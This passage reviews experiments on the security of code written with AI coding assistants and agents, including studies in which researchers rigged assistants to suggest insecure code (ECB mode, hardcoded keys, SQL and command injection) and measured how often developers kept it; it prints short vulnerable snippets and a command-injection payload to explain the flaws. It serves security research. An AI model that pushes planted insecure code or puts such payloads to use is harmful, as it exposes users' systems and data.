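Sandoval and colleagues wanted to show that any harm from AI assistance was small, so they used a non-inferiority test, which drug researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects are no worse than the alternative's. They started by assuming that the assisted group was more than 10% worse, then checked whether the data ruled that out. If they had used an ordinary significance test and found no difference, the groups might have been alike, or the experiment might have been too small to tell.

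Among functions that compiled, the data ruled out the possibility that AI assistance increased severe weaknesses per line of code by more than 10% (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the tests, the data narrowly failed to rule this out (p = 0.06). The second result matters more because developers ship working code. The 10% margin is a convention from medicine, and the researchers acknowledge that another organisation might choose a different one.

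Counting weaknesses per line also makes the assistant look safer, because the assisted group wrote longer code. Its rate per line was up to 22% lower than the control group's, but its rate per function was 5% to 6% higher. Although the rates are close by either measure, the assisted group finished more functions and so produced 56% more severe weaknesses in code that compiled. The professionals who used Copilot for the Gmail task also finished more programs than those who didn't, with about as many faults in each.

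In the assisted group, accepted suggestions, edited or not, made up 34% of the lines and contained 36% of the weaknesses. When the researchers had Codex write five programs without human editing, it averaged 2.02 severe weaknesses per function that compiled, close to the averages for both groups of students.

One common mistake occurred in a function that received a shopping item's name and had to store it. Many participants stored only the name's address, so the list could end up using memory that another part of the program had released. In 17 of the 24 cases examined, the mistake first appeared in a Codex suggestion. In most of the others, the participant wrote it first and Codex then repeated it. One person saw 69 suggestions with this flaw, accepted five, and had four copies of it in the final program.

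Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, revisits the experiment and lists its limitations. C code has so many bugs to begin with that a difference between the groups is easy to miss, and code that is "no worse than control" isn't necessarily safe. Sandoval adds that the result could be the opposite for a web application.

### Copilot on an easy problem and a harder one

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, including 19 graduate students and two professionals, each solve two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. They had an hour for each problem, and the instructions asked for secure code. One problem was to write a sign-in function. The other, which turned out to be harder, was to carry out the transactions listed in a file and then rename the file.

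Two people checked each program by hand for 11 or 12 types of weakness. Its score was the percentage of those types that were absent. They had tried CodeQL, a widely used scanner, but it found none of the weaknesses in their test samples.

The median score on the sign-in problem was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. The median on the harder problem was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without, a difference of one and a half weakness types out of 12. Neither result was close to significant (p = 0.44 and p = 0.36). Of the 17 people with working solutions to both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine scored higher without it.

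Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot improves security on complex problems because people struggling to get anything working stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay the same. This explanation is plausible, but they also state that the result could be chance. The study probably shouldn't count as evidence of a benefit, though later papers often cite it as showing one.

Participants accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions and later edited about a fifth of those. These figures are the closest the early experiments come to measuring how often developers keep suggested code, but they don't separate secure suggestions from insecure ones.

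### Why the three disagree

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Codex, in a separate panel | A smaller Codex model, suggesting as people typed | Copilot |
| People | 33 with, 14 without | 29 with, 29 without | 25, each doing both |
| Tasks | Five short security tasks in three languages | 11 functions of one C program | Two C problems |
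| Score | Share of secure answers | Severe weaknesses per line | Share of weakness types avoided |
| Test | Is there a difference? | Is the harm below 10%? | Is there a difference? |
| Result | Less secure, p = 0.056 overall | Below 10% in code that compiled | No significant difference |

Much of the disagreement between the studies disappears when the tasks are separated by language. Perry and colleagues found harm in Python and JavaScript but no clear effect in C, and the other two teams also found no clear effect in C. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, security depended on a few decisions, such as which cipher or library to use, or whether to keep a user's text separate from a database command. Codex made those decisions badly, and one bad decision made the whole answer insecure. Weaknesses in C come from many small memory errors, which students make about as often as Codex did. An assistant's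 defaults should matter most where a single choice determines whether the code is secure.

The scoring has a similar effect. Perry and colleagues would count an otherwise secure answer as insecure if it used one wrong cipher, while the same mistake would add only one weakness to a total of hundreds in Sandoval and colleagues' study.

Small experiments also have low power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If Codex really does cut the share of secure encryption programs from 43% to 21%, a rough calculation suggests that an experiment with groups of 33 and 14 people would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Asare and colleagues had about nine working solutions in each group for the harder problem, and the scores varied a lot, so they could reliably have detected only a gap of about 25 points or more. They would probably have missed the effect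 of an assistant that removed two of the 12 weakness types from every program.

### Gemini and 159 freelancers

The largest of these experiments is reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (March 2026). Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork, the number they had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version, which ran on a different model. Each group had 53 developers, with 6.5 years of experience on average.

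The task was a small web application in Python with the Flask framework, in which users register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. Developers had two days and took 144 minutes on average. The researchers told all of them to pay attention to security. Two reviewers scored each program out of five, with one point each for resisting cross-site scripting (XSS), forged requests (CSRF) and SQL injection, checking its input, and storing passwords safely. They cross-checked their findings with two scanners.

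The analysis covers only the 138 of 159 programs that worked. The average scores were 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. Jost and colleagues report no significant difference, which is correct by the test they chose, but the result was close to significance. Paid Gemini raised the odds of passing a check by 54% compared with no AI (p = 0.025, or 0.065 after correcting for comparisons among the three groups).

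The average hides very different results for the five flaws. The table shows the share of working programs with each one.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| XSS | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Unchecked input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| CSRF | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Gemini halved the rate of insecure password storage, from 19 of 47 programs without AI to 17 of 91 with it. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.006, which remains significant after correcting for the five flaws examined. Developers in both Gemini groups said it had helped them choose a hashing method, though one reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords in plain text.

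Almost nobody added the CSRF protection that Flask leaves to the developer, with or without Gemini, and only four of the 159 developers mentioned taking any measure against forged requests. The keep rate was more than 90%. Open-source Flask and Sails projects show the same pattern, but the developers in this experiment were being paid and knew that security counted. An assistant that added the protection without being asked could have helped a great deal.

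### Experience against Gemini

Jost and colleagues base their main conclusion on programming experience, warning that Gemini cannot fully replace it. Their estimates don't support such a sharp contrast. In the regression table, the odds of passing a check rise by 23% for each standard deviation of experience, about five years. (The text also gives 43%, which doesn't match the table.) The estimated increase for paid Gemini is 54%, larger than either figure. The effect of experience was statistically significant and the effect of Gemini narrowly missed significance, but that isn't evidence that experience helps more. Both estimates are uncertain, and experience explained only about 4% of the variation in scores.

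Developers with security experience did slightly worse than those without, scoring 1.95 compared with 2.20. The two groups scored the same without AI, but with paid Gemini, those with security experience averaged 2.00 and those without averaged 2.68. Perhaps the inexperienced developers accepted more of Gemini's suggestions unchanged, and those suggestions were better than what the experienced developers wrote themselves. That would be the reverse of what Perry and colleagues saw with Codex, and it would make sense if the tools' defaults had improved. But the 2.68 comes from 19 people, and nobody tested the pattern directly.

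Developers who used AI were only slightly more confident in their programs' security than those who didn't, a much smaller gap than Perry and colleagues found. Developers rated their programs' security at 5.2 out of 7 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini. All three groups were overconfident, since the average program failed about three of the five checks.

The researchers collected programs and survey answers but no prompts, so there is no way to tell which good choices Gemini made without being asked. The developers had received a security instruction, and some passed it on to Gemini. One had Gemini complete the task, then asked it to rewrite the functions to make them secure. The study therefore measures how developers and Gemini perform together under a security instruction, which is an easier test than everyday use.

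### Fourteen professionals and an agent

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers do when nobody mentions security, as is the case in most everyday work. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security, and 14 of them then did a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose to add a feature, start a new project, or fix a bug, depending on which resembled their work. None of the task descriptions asked for security.

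None of the 14 developers put a security requirement in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed security in an interview and some had named the relevant types of flaw. (One passage in the paper says 12 of the 14, but the abstract and the rest of the text say none.) Two developers noticed problems that the task hadn't mentioned. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

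The feature task was to write the part of a server that updates a user's profile. The request would contain a user's ID, a display name and a short biography. The agent's code worked roughly like this:

```python
data = request.get_json()
user = User.query.get(data["user_id"])
user.display_name = data["display_name"]
```

The sender of the request chooses the ID, so any user can change another user's profile. One developer, with only about two years of experience, noticed this immediately. The server should have taken the ID from the logged-in session, but the task description asked for it in the request. The agent followed the description and left out a check that nobody had requested.

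The other developer who found a security problem was fixing a bug that mixed up simultaneous uploads. After the fix, this developer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, which no one else did, and it mentioned attacks that overload the server. Years of experience didn't predict who would notice a problem, but two successes are hardly enough to show a pattern.

A first prompt that describes only what the program should do leaves every other decision to the agent, such as where to get the user's ID and whether to check it. Those choices stay in the code unless the developer later reviews it for security or asks about it. Across three generations of tools, developers have rarely asked about security. Codex users in Perry and colleagues' experiment mentioned it in 1% of their prompts, and only a few of the Copilot users in Mousavi and colleagues' study did, although both groups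 knew that security was the focus.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI tools move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. The study had no control group, so its evidence for this shift is what developers said in interviews. Developers without an agent might have forgotten the same check, as people did long before AI. The sample was also small, with 14 developers, some of them recruited through personal contacts. None of them asked for security at the start, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be as high as one in five. One participant admitted to being satisfied with the code only because this was a study.

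The study shows that competent professionals who know about security can leave it out of their prompts, in which case the security of the first draft depends on the agent's defaults. It can't show how often that draft is insecure, because the researchers didn't score every program against a fixed list of flaws. It also can't show how often developers keep insecure code, because some of the 12 participants may not have received any.

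A few participants had adopted safeguards on their own, without an employer or tool prompting them. One had taken away an agent's permission to write files after it made unwanted changes, and another wrote a configuration file with coding rules before starting.

### No trial of current agents

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published randomized experiment that compares developers with and without a current coding agent and scores the security of their work. The closest are the Gemini experiment and one by Mousavi and colleagues that used Copilot running on GPT-4o. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on repairing known vulnerabilities with an AI model, and checks whether a patch that passes the tests also stops an attack. This experiment is more relevant to the catch rate than to defaults.

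Controlled trials of AI assistants are getting harder to run because it is hard to find people who will work without AI, and harder to keep them. In the Gemini study, one pilot participant quit after learning that AI was not allowed, so the researchers stopped telling people what the study was about. Seven people in the no-AI group then used AI and were excluded. Of the 47 in that group whose programs worked, 34 said they would have liked AI help. Mousavi and colleagues excluded five of 49 people for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the task they were meant to do alone. Models also change faster than researchers can recruit participants, run a trial and publish the results.

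### Having an assistant and having a secure one

All of these experiments compare developers who have an AI assistant with developers who don't. Testing whether secure defaults reduce vulnerabilities would require comparing an assistant that makes safe choices where the developer hasn't specified any with the same assistant making unsafe ones. A new trial of the latest agent with the same design as the earlier experiments would not provide that comparison.

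The two can give opposite impressions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers working alone make 40% of their security choices insecurely. An assistant starts them with an insecure default half the time. They keep 75% of the insecure defaults and override 5% of the secure ones. The share of insecure choices with the assistant is then

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.40

The trial would find no difference between the groups only because the assistant's mix of good and bad defaults happened to match what people do on their own, much as Codex matched the students writing C. The defaults still matter, because the share with vulnerabilities would fall to 5% if every default were secure.

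Even a trial that finds harm from an AI assistant doesn't show whether secure defaults would help. Codex may have made encryption worse because it suggested bad ciphers, or because it kept people from looking at the documentation, and a secure default would fix only the first problem. To separate these causes, and to measure how often people keep a bad suggestion or override a good one, an experiment has to give everyone the same assistant and vary only what it suggests.

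## Experiments in which the assistant suggested insecure code on purpose

Two experiments partly follow that design. In each, the researchers built an assistant that suggested the same insecure code to everyone who asked, then examined what the developers submitted.

Careful developers probably get better code from an ordinary assistant and also read it more closely, and these two effects are hard to separate. If everyone gets the same insecure suggestion, the finished programs differ because of what people did with it, so the share who leave the flaw in is close to a direct measurement of the keep rate. Measuring the override rate would require a second group whose assistant suggests secure code.

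### Thirty professionals and four planted flaws

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 30 professional developers from three software companies each did three short Python tasks. Ten had a chat-style tool that writes code from an English description, ten had a completion tool that suggests code as the developer types, and ten had no AI tool. Each group included four people who worked in cybersecurity. The researchers didn't tell the developers that the study was about security or that they had rigged the tools to suggest insecure code.

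The tasks were to encrypt users' social security numbers, to fetch student records from a database, and to find the internet address that belongs to a domain name. The rigged tools suggested four insecure choices. Two were in the encryption task, where the suggested code used ECB mode and a key written into the program. In the database task, the code pasted the user's text straight into the command, which allows SQL injection. For the domain names, the code looked something like this:

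```python
command = "nslookup " + domain
subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True)
```

The setting `shell=True` passes the whole text to the operating system's command line. If someone enters `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` as the domain, the computer looks up the address and then prints a system file. This flaw is called command injection.

The table shows the number of developers whose code was insecure on each choice and, in brackets, how many of them had used the planted code.

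| Choice | Chat-style tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database command | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| System command | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |
| All four | 34 of 40 (33) | 24 of 40 (13) | 16 of 38 |

Developers with the chat-style tool made insecure choices about twice as often as those without a tool (85% against 42%). Oh and colleagues report highly significant differences among the groups, but their tests treat 118 choices by 30 people as if each came from a different person. A fairer test, which compares developers' individual totals between the chat-style and no-tool groups, still gives a p-value below 0.01.

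The planted suggestion made no visible difference on the database task, because nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the same flaw themselves. The tenth said they had arrived at the safe version by accident, by changing the code until the errors went away.

The rigged assistant did harm where developers would otherwise have started from something safe. Those without a tool searched the web for encryption code, and four of them found the same page, whose example generated a random key and used a secure mode. For the system command, eight of the ten never considered `shell=True`. Python leaves it off by default, so they avoided the vulnerability without knowing about it. The rigged assistant overrode that secure default in the code it suggested.

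### What the developers checked

People using the chat-style tool typed a short description, skimmed the answer, ran it and submitted it if the output looked right. Four of the ten said they were not confident that they understood the code.

The three who departed from the suggestions had mixed reasons. One changed ECB to a secure mode but kept a fixed key. She didn't open the tool for the system command because she had noticed after the previous task that "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go". Another rejected most of the suggestions because of worries about whether they would work, not whether they were secure, and would have used code from a tool known to be reliable.

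The third developer tried hard to be secure throughout. They corrected the database command, then tried to replace the fixed encryption key with a random one, but hit errors, ran short of time and used the planted key after all. For the system command, they kept `shell=True` and added a filter that rejects any domain containing `|` or `%`. Oh and colleagues count that as secure, but the filter allows semicolons, so the attack shown above would still work.

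Security specialists did no better overall. With the chat-style tool, 12 of their 16 choices were insecure, compared with 22 of 24 for the other developers. With the completion tool, 13 of their 16 were insecure, compared with 11 of 24. These groups had four and six people, so I conclude only that a job in security gave no reliable protection. When asked afterwards, most of the specialists knew about these kinds of flaw, but they had concentrated on getting the program to work, and one said "I'm so rushed to finish the solution".

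### Why the completion tool did less harm

Only 13 of the 40 choices made with the completion tool used the planted code. This 33% is not the rate at which developers kept the planted suggestion, because many never received it. Most began by searching the web. Half of the group pasted in complete snippets, which left the tool nothing to complete. Others typed from an open web page and tended to ignore suggestions because they already knew the next line.

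Developers accepted the insecure suggestions when they were fixing errors. One developer, a security specialist, had already chosen CBC mode when he hit an unrelated error. While fixing it, he accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB without question. After an error about key length, he also accepted the planted key, trusting the tool to supply one of the right length.

The timing of a suggestion seems to matter a good deal. A tool that writes the first draft sets the starting point for the code that follows, while a tool that completes lines competes with whatever the developer has already found. Coding agents write the first draft and usually the later ones too, so they are closer to the chat-style tool.

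Before the lab experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, though 83% had been paid to program. About 51% said they always or often trusted code from completion tools, but only 12% said so of tools that generate code from a description. Based on these answers, one would have predicted the opposite of the lab result. The lab participants were different people, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that low trust makes people check code carefully.

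The survey suggests why. Of the 140 people who explained their distrust of code generators, 80% complained that the code was wrong or didn't fit their needs. Only three people in the survey named security as a reason. Developers check whether the code works, so planted code that runs correctly passes. Many would also have struggled to spot the flaw if they had looked for it. When asked to find the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code, 41% found the badly handled key, 18.5% found the encryption flaw and 8% found both.

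### Developers who had a warning

The other experiment tested whether security advice and warnings help developers. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task under four conditions. In three of them, developers used a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had built to suggest MD5, a hash function (a one-way scrambler) so fast that an attacker can test large numbers of guesses. The interventions were security prompts, warnings that the assistant's suggestion was insecure, and written guidelines from NIST and from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security.

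All three measures improved the developers' awareness of security. Even so, 32% of those told that the recommendation was insecure accepted a weak implementation. They believed it was secure, and many were confident.

Code is a more reliable outcome than awareness, so the 32% matters more, but it is imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 19 people. If only one group got the warning, 32% would be 6 of 19, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 54%. If the figure pools all three groups with the rigged assistant, it would be 18 of 57, with an interval of 21% to 44%.

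Warnings were less effective in one of Fischer and colleagues' tasks on the modified Stack Overflow, where 62% of the nudged group's solutions came from insecure code that carried a clear warning. A developer who sees a warning still has to judge whether it is right and find a better alternative. Someone who doesn't know that MD5 is unsuitable for passwords is poorly equipped to do either.

### Two estimates of the keep rate

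The chat-style group in the study by Oh and colleagues kept the insecure choice in 35 of 40 cases, if swapping one insecure choice for another counts as keeping the first, as it does above. The 35 are the 33 planted choices, one fixed key that a developer wrote independently, and the system command with the leaky filter.

| Situation | Keep rate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-style tool, no warning (Oh and colleagues) | 88% | 70% to 100% |
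| Assistant suggesting MD5, after a warning (Serafini and colleagues) | 32% | 15% to 54% |

The first range is wide because the 40 choices came from only ten people, seven of whom kept all four flaws. The tasks, people and assistants all differed between the two rows, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the warning. Still, the warned freelancers would probably have accepted the insecure code at least as often without the warning, because it's hard to see why a warning would make anyone more likely to accept it.

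The artificial setting is a bigger worry than sampling error. Oh and colleagues paid participants $12 for the session, and the tasks had nothing to do with their jobs. Developers may take more care over their own product, which would make 88% too high. But 88% could also be too low, because developers at work have deadlines and larger programs, and the social security numbers in the encryption task were a fairly strong hint that security mattered. Neither study had a reviewer or a scanner check the code after the developer, so both figures describe code before the catch rate is applied.

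### Would secure suggestions stick as well?

If developers accept insecure code because they check only that it runs, they should accept secure code for the same reason. The lab study offers some support for this. Several developers in the no-tool group ended up with strong encryption because the first example they found happened to be strong. In the completion group, the developers without a security background who wrote secure code mostly couldn't explain it in the interviews. They had copied examples that worked.

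The system command allows a crude comparison within one experiment. With an assistant that suggested `shell=True`, eight of ten programs were insecure, counting the leaky filter. With no assistant and only Python's own secure default, two of ten were. Treating the first as the keep rate k and the second as the override rate o gives k − o = 0.6, which is large. But this estimate rests on 20 people, a library's silent default isn't quite the same as an assistant's suggestion, and the secure version of that call takes the developer almost no extra effort.

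Other secure choices take more work. A random encryption key has to be stored somewhere, and ECB needs no initialization vector while the better modes do. Both developers described above who switched from a secure choice to a planted one did so after an error. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, saw students replace the secure password library that ChatGPT had recommended with a weaker hash that needed no installation. Developers seem to need knowledge to reject insecure code, and few applied it, but an error message and some impatience are enough for them to abandon secure code. I therefore expect the override rate for secure suggestions like these to be higher than the 12% that perfect symmetry implies.

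How much higher decides what a secure default is worth, since the gain depends on k − o. Starting from 88%, an override rate of 12% would cut insecure choices by 86%, and an override rate of 30% would still cut them by about two-thirds. Starting from the warned rate of 32%, an override rate of 30% would leave almost nothing to gain. (The 12% and 30% are assumptions, since neither experiment measured the override rate for an assistant's suggestions.)

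It also matters whether the security is in the code or only in the advice beside it. One of Yardim and colleagues' students used everything in a ChatGPT answer except its recommendation to hash the password with bcrypt. A recommendation that the developer has to act on isn't a default, and developers will probably ignore good security advice if the code that comes with it doesn't implement it.

### Newer tools

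No later experiment appears to have planted suggestions in a current assistant or agent, or randomly assigned developers to secure and insecure versions of the same tool. The rigged tools in the lab study used a model that was small even for 2023.

The planted flaws are also out of date. The open-weight models that Rashidi tested already choose strong password hashes, so an assistant that proposes MD5 is no longer typical. This lowers d, the share of choices that start out insecure, but it is weak evidence about k, which depends on the developer. The limited evidence on k with newer tools is consistent with the earlier findings, since the professionals whom Bappy and colleagues watched seldom questioned the security of their agent's code.

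The insecure defaults that remain may be harder to notice than the planted ones. A developer can look up MD5 and ECB, or a colleague can recognise them, and `shell=True` is visible in the code. Nothing in the code shows that a hostname check is missing, and nobody in the Copilot experiment on Java added one. The 88% figure could well be too low for flaws of that sort.

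## Password storage, tested before and after AI assistants

Computer scientist Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues have given developers nearly the same password-storage task since 2017, first without AI assistants and later with them, and have scored every result on the same scale.

The task is to finish the registration page of a social network, written in Java. The page saves each new customer's name, email address and password in a database. The database stores whatever text it receives, so the default is to save the password in plaintext, exactly as the customer typed it. The page works, but this default is insecure because anyone who steals the database gets every password, including those that customers also use elsewhere.

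### Hashing, salting and slow hashes

A hash function turns text into a scrambled value of fixed length that can't practically be reversed. The site stores this hash instead of the password. When the customer logs in, the program hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has the hashes can still guess passwords by hashing likely ones, such as `123456` and `password`, and looking for matches.

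A salt is a random value, different for each customer, that the program combines with the password before hashing and stores beside the hash. Without salts, customers with the same password have the same hash, so a thief can test each guess against every customer at once or look the hashes up in a precomputed table.

Graphics cards can compute billions of general-purpose hashes such as MD5 and SHA-256 per second. Slow hashes such as bcrypt and PBKDF2 repeat the work thousands of times, which adds a fraction of a second to a legitimate login but slows every guess by someone who has stolen the hashes. Argon2 and scrypt are also memory-hard, so each guess needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to run many guesses in parallel.

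In a hypothetical example, a site has 100,000 customers, and a thief has a list of 10 billion likely passwords and can compute 10 billion fast hashes per second. Without salts, the thief can check the whole list against every customer's password in one second. With salts, the thief has to go through the list again for each customer, which takes a little over a day. With salts and 10,000 rounds of hashing per guess, the same search takes about 32 years.

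### A score from 0 to 7

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, introduced the scale that the later studies kept:

| What the program does | Points |
|---|---|
| Hashes the password | 1 |
| Adds a salt | 1 |
| Produces a hash of at least 160 bits | 1 |
| Repeats the work (10,000 rounds for PBKDF2, 1,024 for bcrypt) | 1 (half a point for 1,000 rounds of PBKDF2) |
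| Uses a memory-hard function | 1 |
| Generates the salt randomly | 1 |
| Uses a salt of at least 32 bits | 1 |

A program that calls a standard bcrypt library with its default settings scores 6, which the researchers treat as the industry standard. To earn the seventh point, a program must use a memory-hard function.

The scale is crude in the middle. One round of SHA-256 with a good salt scores 5. So does a salted PBKDF2 hash with 65,536 rounds if its output is only 128 bits long, although each guess takes the thief tens of thousands of times as much computation. In the example above, that lengthens the attack from a day to many decades. The number of programs that reach 6 is therefore easier to interpret than an average score of 3 or 4.

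### Students with and without a security instruction

In 2017 the researchers gave the task to 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn, who had up to eight hours and earned 100 euros. The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the others only that the study was about how easy Java tools are to use.

Seven of the ten students given the instruction hashed the passwords, compared with none of the ten who weren't. Four of the seven scored 6. One student who stored the passwords in plaintext despite the instruction gave laziness as the reason.

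Knowledge of hashing did not explain which students stored passwords securely. In interviews afterwards, all five students who had used the Spring framework without a security instruction showed a good understanding of hashing, yet they had stored passwords in plaintext. Another student, who had received the instruction, could explain neither hashing nor salting but scored 6 because a Spring function handled both. In an earlier trial run, some participants knew how to hash passwords but did not think to do it until they saw questions about password security in the final questionnaire and went back to add hashing to their code.

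In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) enlarged the sample to 40 students, 18 of them from the first study. Without the instruction, none of 20 students submitted code that hashed passwords, and only two tried. One of the two had working code but accidentally deleted part of it, could not fix the resulting errors, and submitted a version that stored passwords in plaintext. With the instruction, 14 of 20 tried and 12 succeeded.

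The size of the task probably matters too. Acar and others asked 307 GitHub users to fill in a single function for storing login details. Nobody asked them to make it secure, yet only 17.4% stored the password in plaintext. They were more experienced than the students, but their task also focused on the password, which for the students was one field on a form they were struggling to connect to a database.

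### What Spring's password function added

Half of the 40 students used Spring, which includes a password function that creates a random salt and runs bcrypt with a reasonable number of rounds. The other half used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has no such function, so they had to write the code themselves or find a library.

| Instruction | Spring | JSF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 hashed | 0 of 10 hashed |
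| Store passwords securely | 7 of 10 hashed, all scoring 6 | 5 of 10 hashed, scoring 2 to 6 |

Spring's function is opt-in, like the forged-request protection in Sails that few developers turned on. It didn't help students who weren't thinking about security. The defaults inside the function seem to have helped those who were, because they didn't have to choose a salt or a number of rounds. The difference in scores between the two frameworks was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.20), but the same pattern appeared later among company developers.

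The researchers looked for a framework that hashes passwords unless the developer turns hashing off, and found none. They explained that a framework cannot easily tell a password from other text it stores. An AI assistant can do this more easily because it reads the program's code, including field names such as `password`. In principle, it could make hashing the default.

### Copied code went with secure code

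All 12 students who hashed the passwords had copied the code from a website, and no student who pasted no code produced a secure solution. This seems to be the opposite of the Stack Overflow experiments, in which copying spread insecure code.

The researchers did not assign anyone to copy, though, and a student who never thinks about password security has no reason to look for hashing code to paste. The result is better evidence that people look for an example once they have decided to write security code. The examples happened to be good, and nine of the 12 scored 6.

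Students could still go wrong when an example was incomplete. One merged code from four websites, including a function that took a salt as an input. The example did not show how to create the salt, so the student left it out and scored 2. Two others started from web examples that stored passwords in plaintext. The student who had been given a security instruction then added a bcrypt library and scored 6, while the other kept the plaintext storage.

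### Freelancers and company developers

Of the 28 students who had not stored the passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer, built a website for the fake company, and hired 43 freelancers through Freelancer.com to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. All of the freelancers used JSF. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plaintext, the researchers, posing as the client, replied that the password was readable and asked for it to be stored securely.

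The freelancers behaved much like the students. The security instruction had a significant effect, whereas paying 200 euros instead of 100 did not. Several freelancers said afterwards that they would have protected the passwords without a reminder, but they had first sent an insecure version.

Some of the developers used Base64, which rewrites data in ordinary letters and digits. It turns `hunter2` into `aHVudGVyMg==`, which looks scrambled, but anyone can reverse it without a key. These developers had replaced one insecure choice with another and believed they had solved the problem.

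The last group was 36 developers employed by companies. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports that they submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either students or freelancers. But the security instruction and the choice of framework also made a significant difference for them.

### Eighty freelancers after ChatGPT

Yardim and colleagues repeated the task with AI assistants available. Between February and June 2024 they hired 80 freelancers through Upwork, who averaged almost seven years of Java experience. The researchers did not hide that the task was for a study, because an earlier replication had found that knowing this made no difference to how developers stored passwords. The freelancers all worked in JSF and could use any tool they liked.

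The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of four groups. One received no extra instruction, one had to use an AI assistant of their choice, one had to store the passwords securely, and one had to do both. The researchers then asked anyone who had stored passwords in plaintext to make the storage secure. The table combines the published averages with counts from the paper's list of individual submissions.

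| Instruction | Mean first score | First score of 6 | Plaintext at first | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 of 20 | 15 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 0 of 20 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Be secure | 4.0 | 10 of 20 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Use AI and be secure | 3.3 | 9 of 20 | 6 | 3.9 |

Of the 80 people, 41 first submitted code that stored passwords in plaintext. The paper's text gives seven for the last group, which would make the total 42, but its list of submissions shows six.

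The security instruction had the clearest effect. Both groups that received it scored significantly higher than both groups that did not, although the difference between the last group and the first was only just significant (p = 0.048 after correction). Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the security instruction very probably caused the higher scores.

These numbers also give an estimate of the keep rate. If only a salted slow hash counts as secure, 34 of the 38 working programs written without a security instruction (89%) kept an insecure choice. That is close to the 88% for developers whose rigged assistant suggested insecure code, although here developers could keep the insecure choice by doing nothing. With a security instruction, 18 of 40 programs (45%) kept one, and about half of those had replaced plaintext with a fast hash such as SHA-256 or MD5.

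A later one-sentence request from the client improved many of the submissions. Of the 41 people asked to fix their plaintext password storage, 35 sent a new version, and 19 of these scored 6. The other six, who had all used Base64, saw no need to change anything. Several of them were confident that Base64 or the database had already encrypted the passwords.

Yardim and colleagues conclude that telling people to use AI did not weaken the security instruction, but people told to use AI scored lower than their counterparts in both pairs of groups, on both first and final submissions. The differences in first scores were far from significant. However, the researchers had chosen the sample size expecting the AI instruction to raise scores by more than two points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate harm. For the final scores of the first two groups, 5.2 and 3.4, a rough rank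 test on the published list gives a p-value of about 0.02. That is one comparison picked out of several, so it is only a reason to repeat the experiment.

### The 46 people who chose to use AI

Forty of the 80 participants were randomly assigned to use an AI assistant, but 12 of them didn't, and 18 of the other 40 used one anyway, so actual use wasn't random. Most of the 46 people who used an assistant used ChatGPT.

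| Instruction | Mean first score, AI users | Mean first score, others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Use AI | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Be secure | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Use AI and be secure | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The paper emphasises the last row, where the gap is large and statistically significant (p = 0.014). But the seven people in the right-hand column had already ignored one of their two instructions, and six of them submitted plaintext at first. The gap may therefore reflect how closely people read the task description more than what the assistant contributed. Three of the seven said they believed their first version was secure, so carelessness is not the whole explanation.

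In the groups that were free to choose whether to use AI, those who used it and those who didn't scored about the same. Among everyone who worked without a security instruction, 17 of 20 working programs made with AI first stored passwords in plaintext, compared with 15 of 18 made without it. The assistant could have written the bcrypt call, but it made almost no difference because people asked it only for a working registration page.

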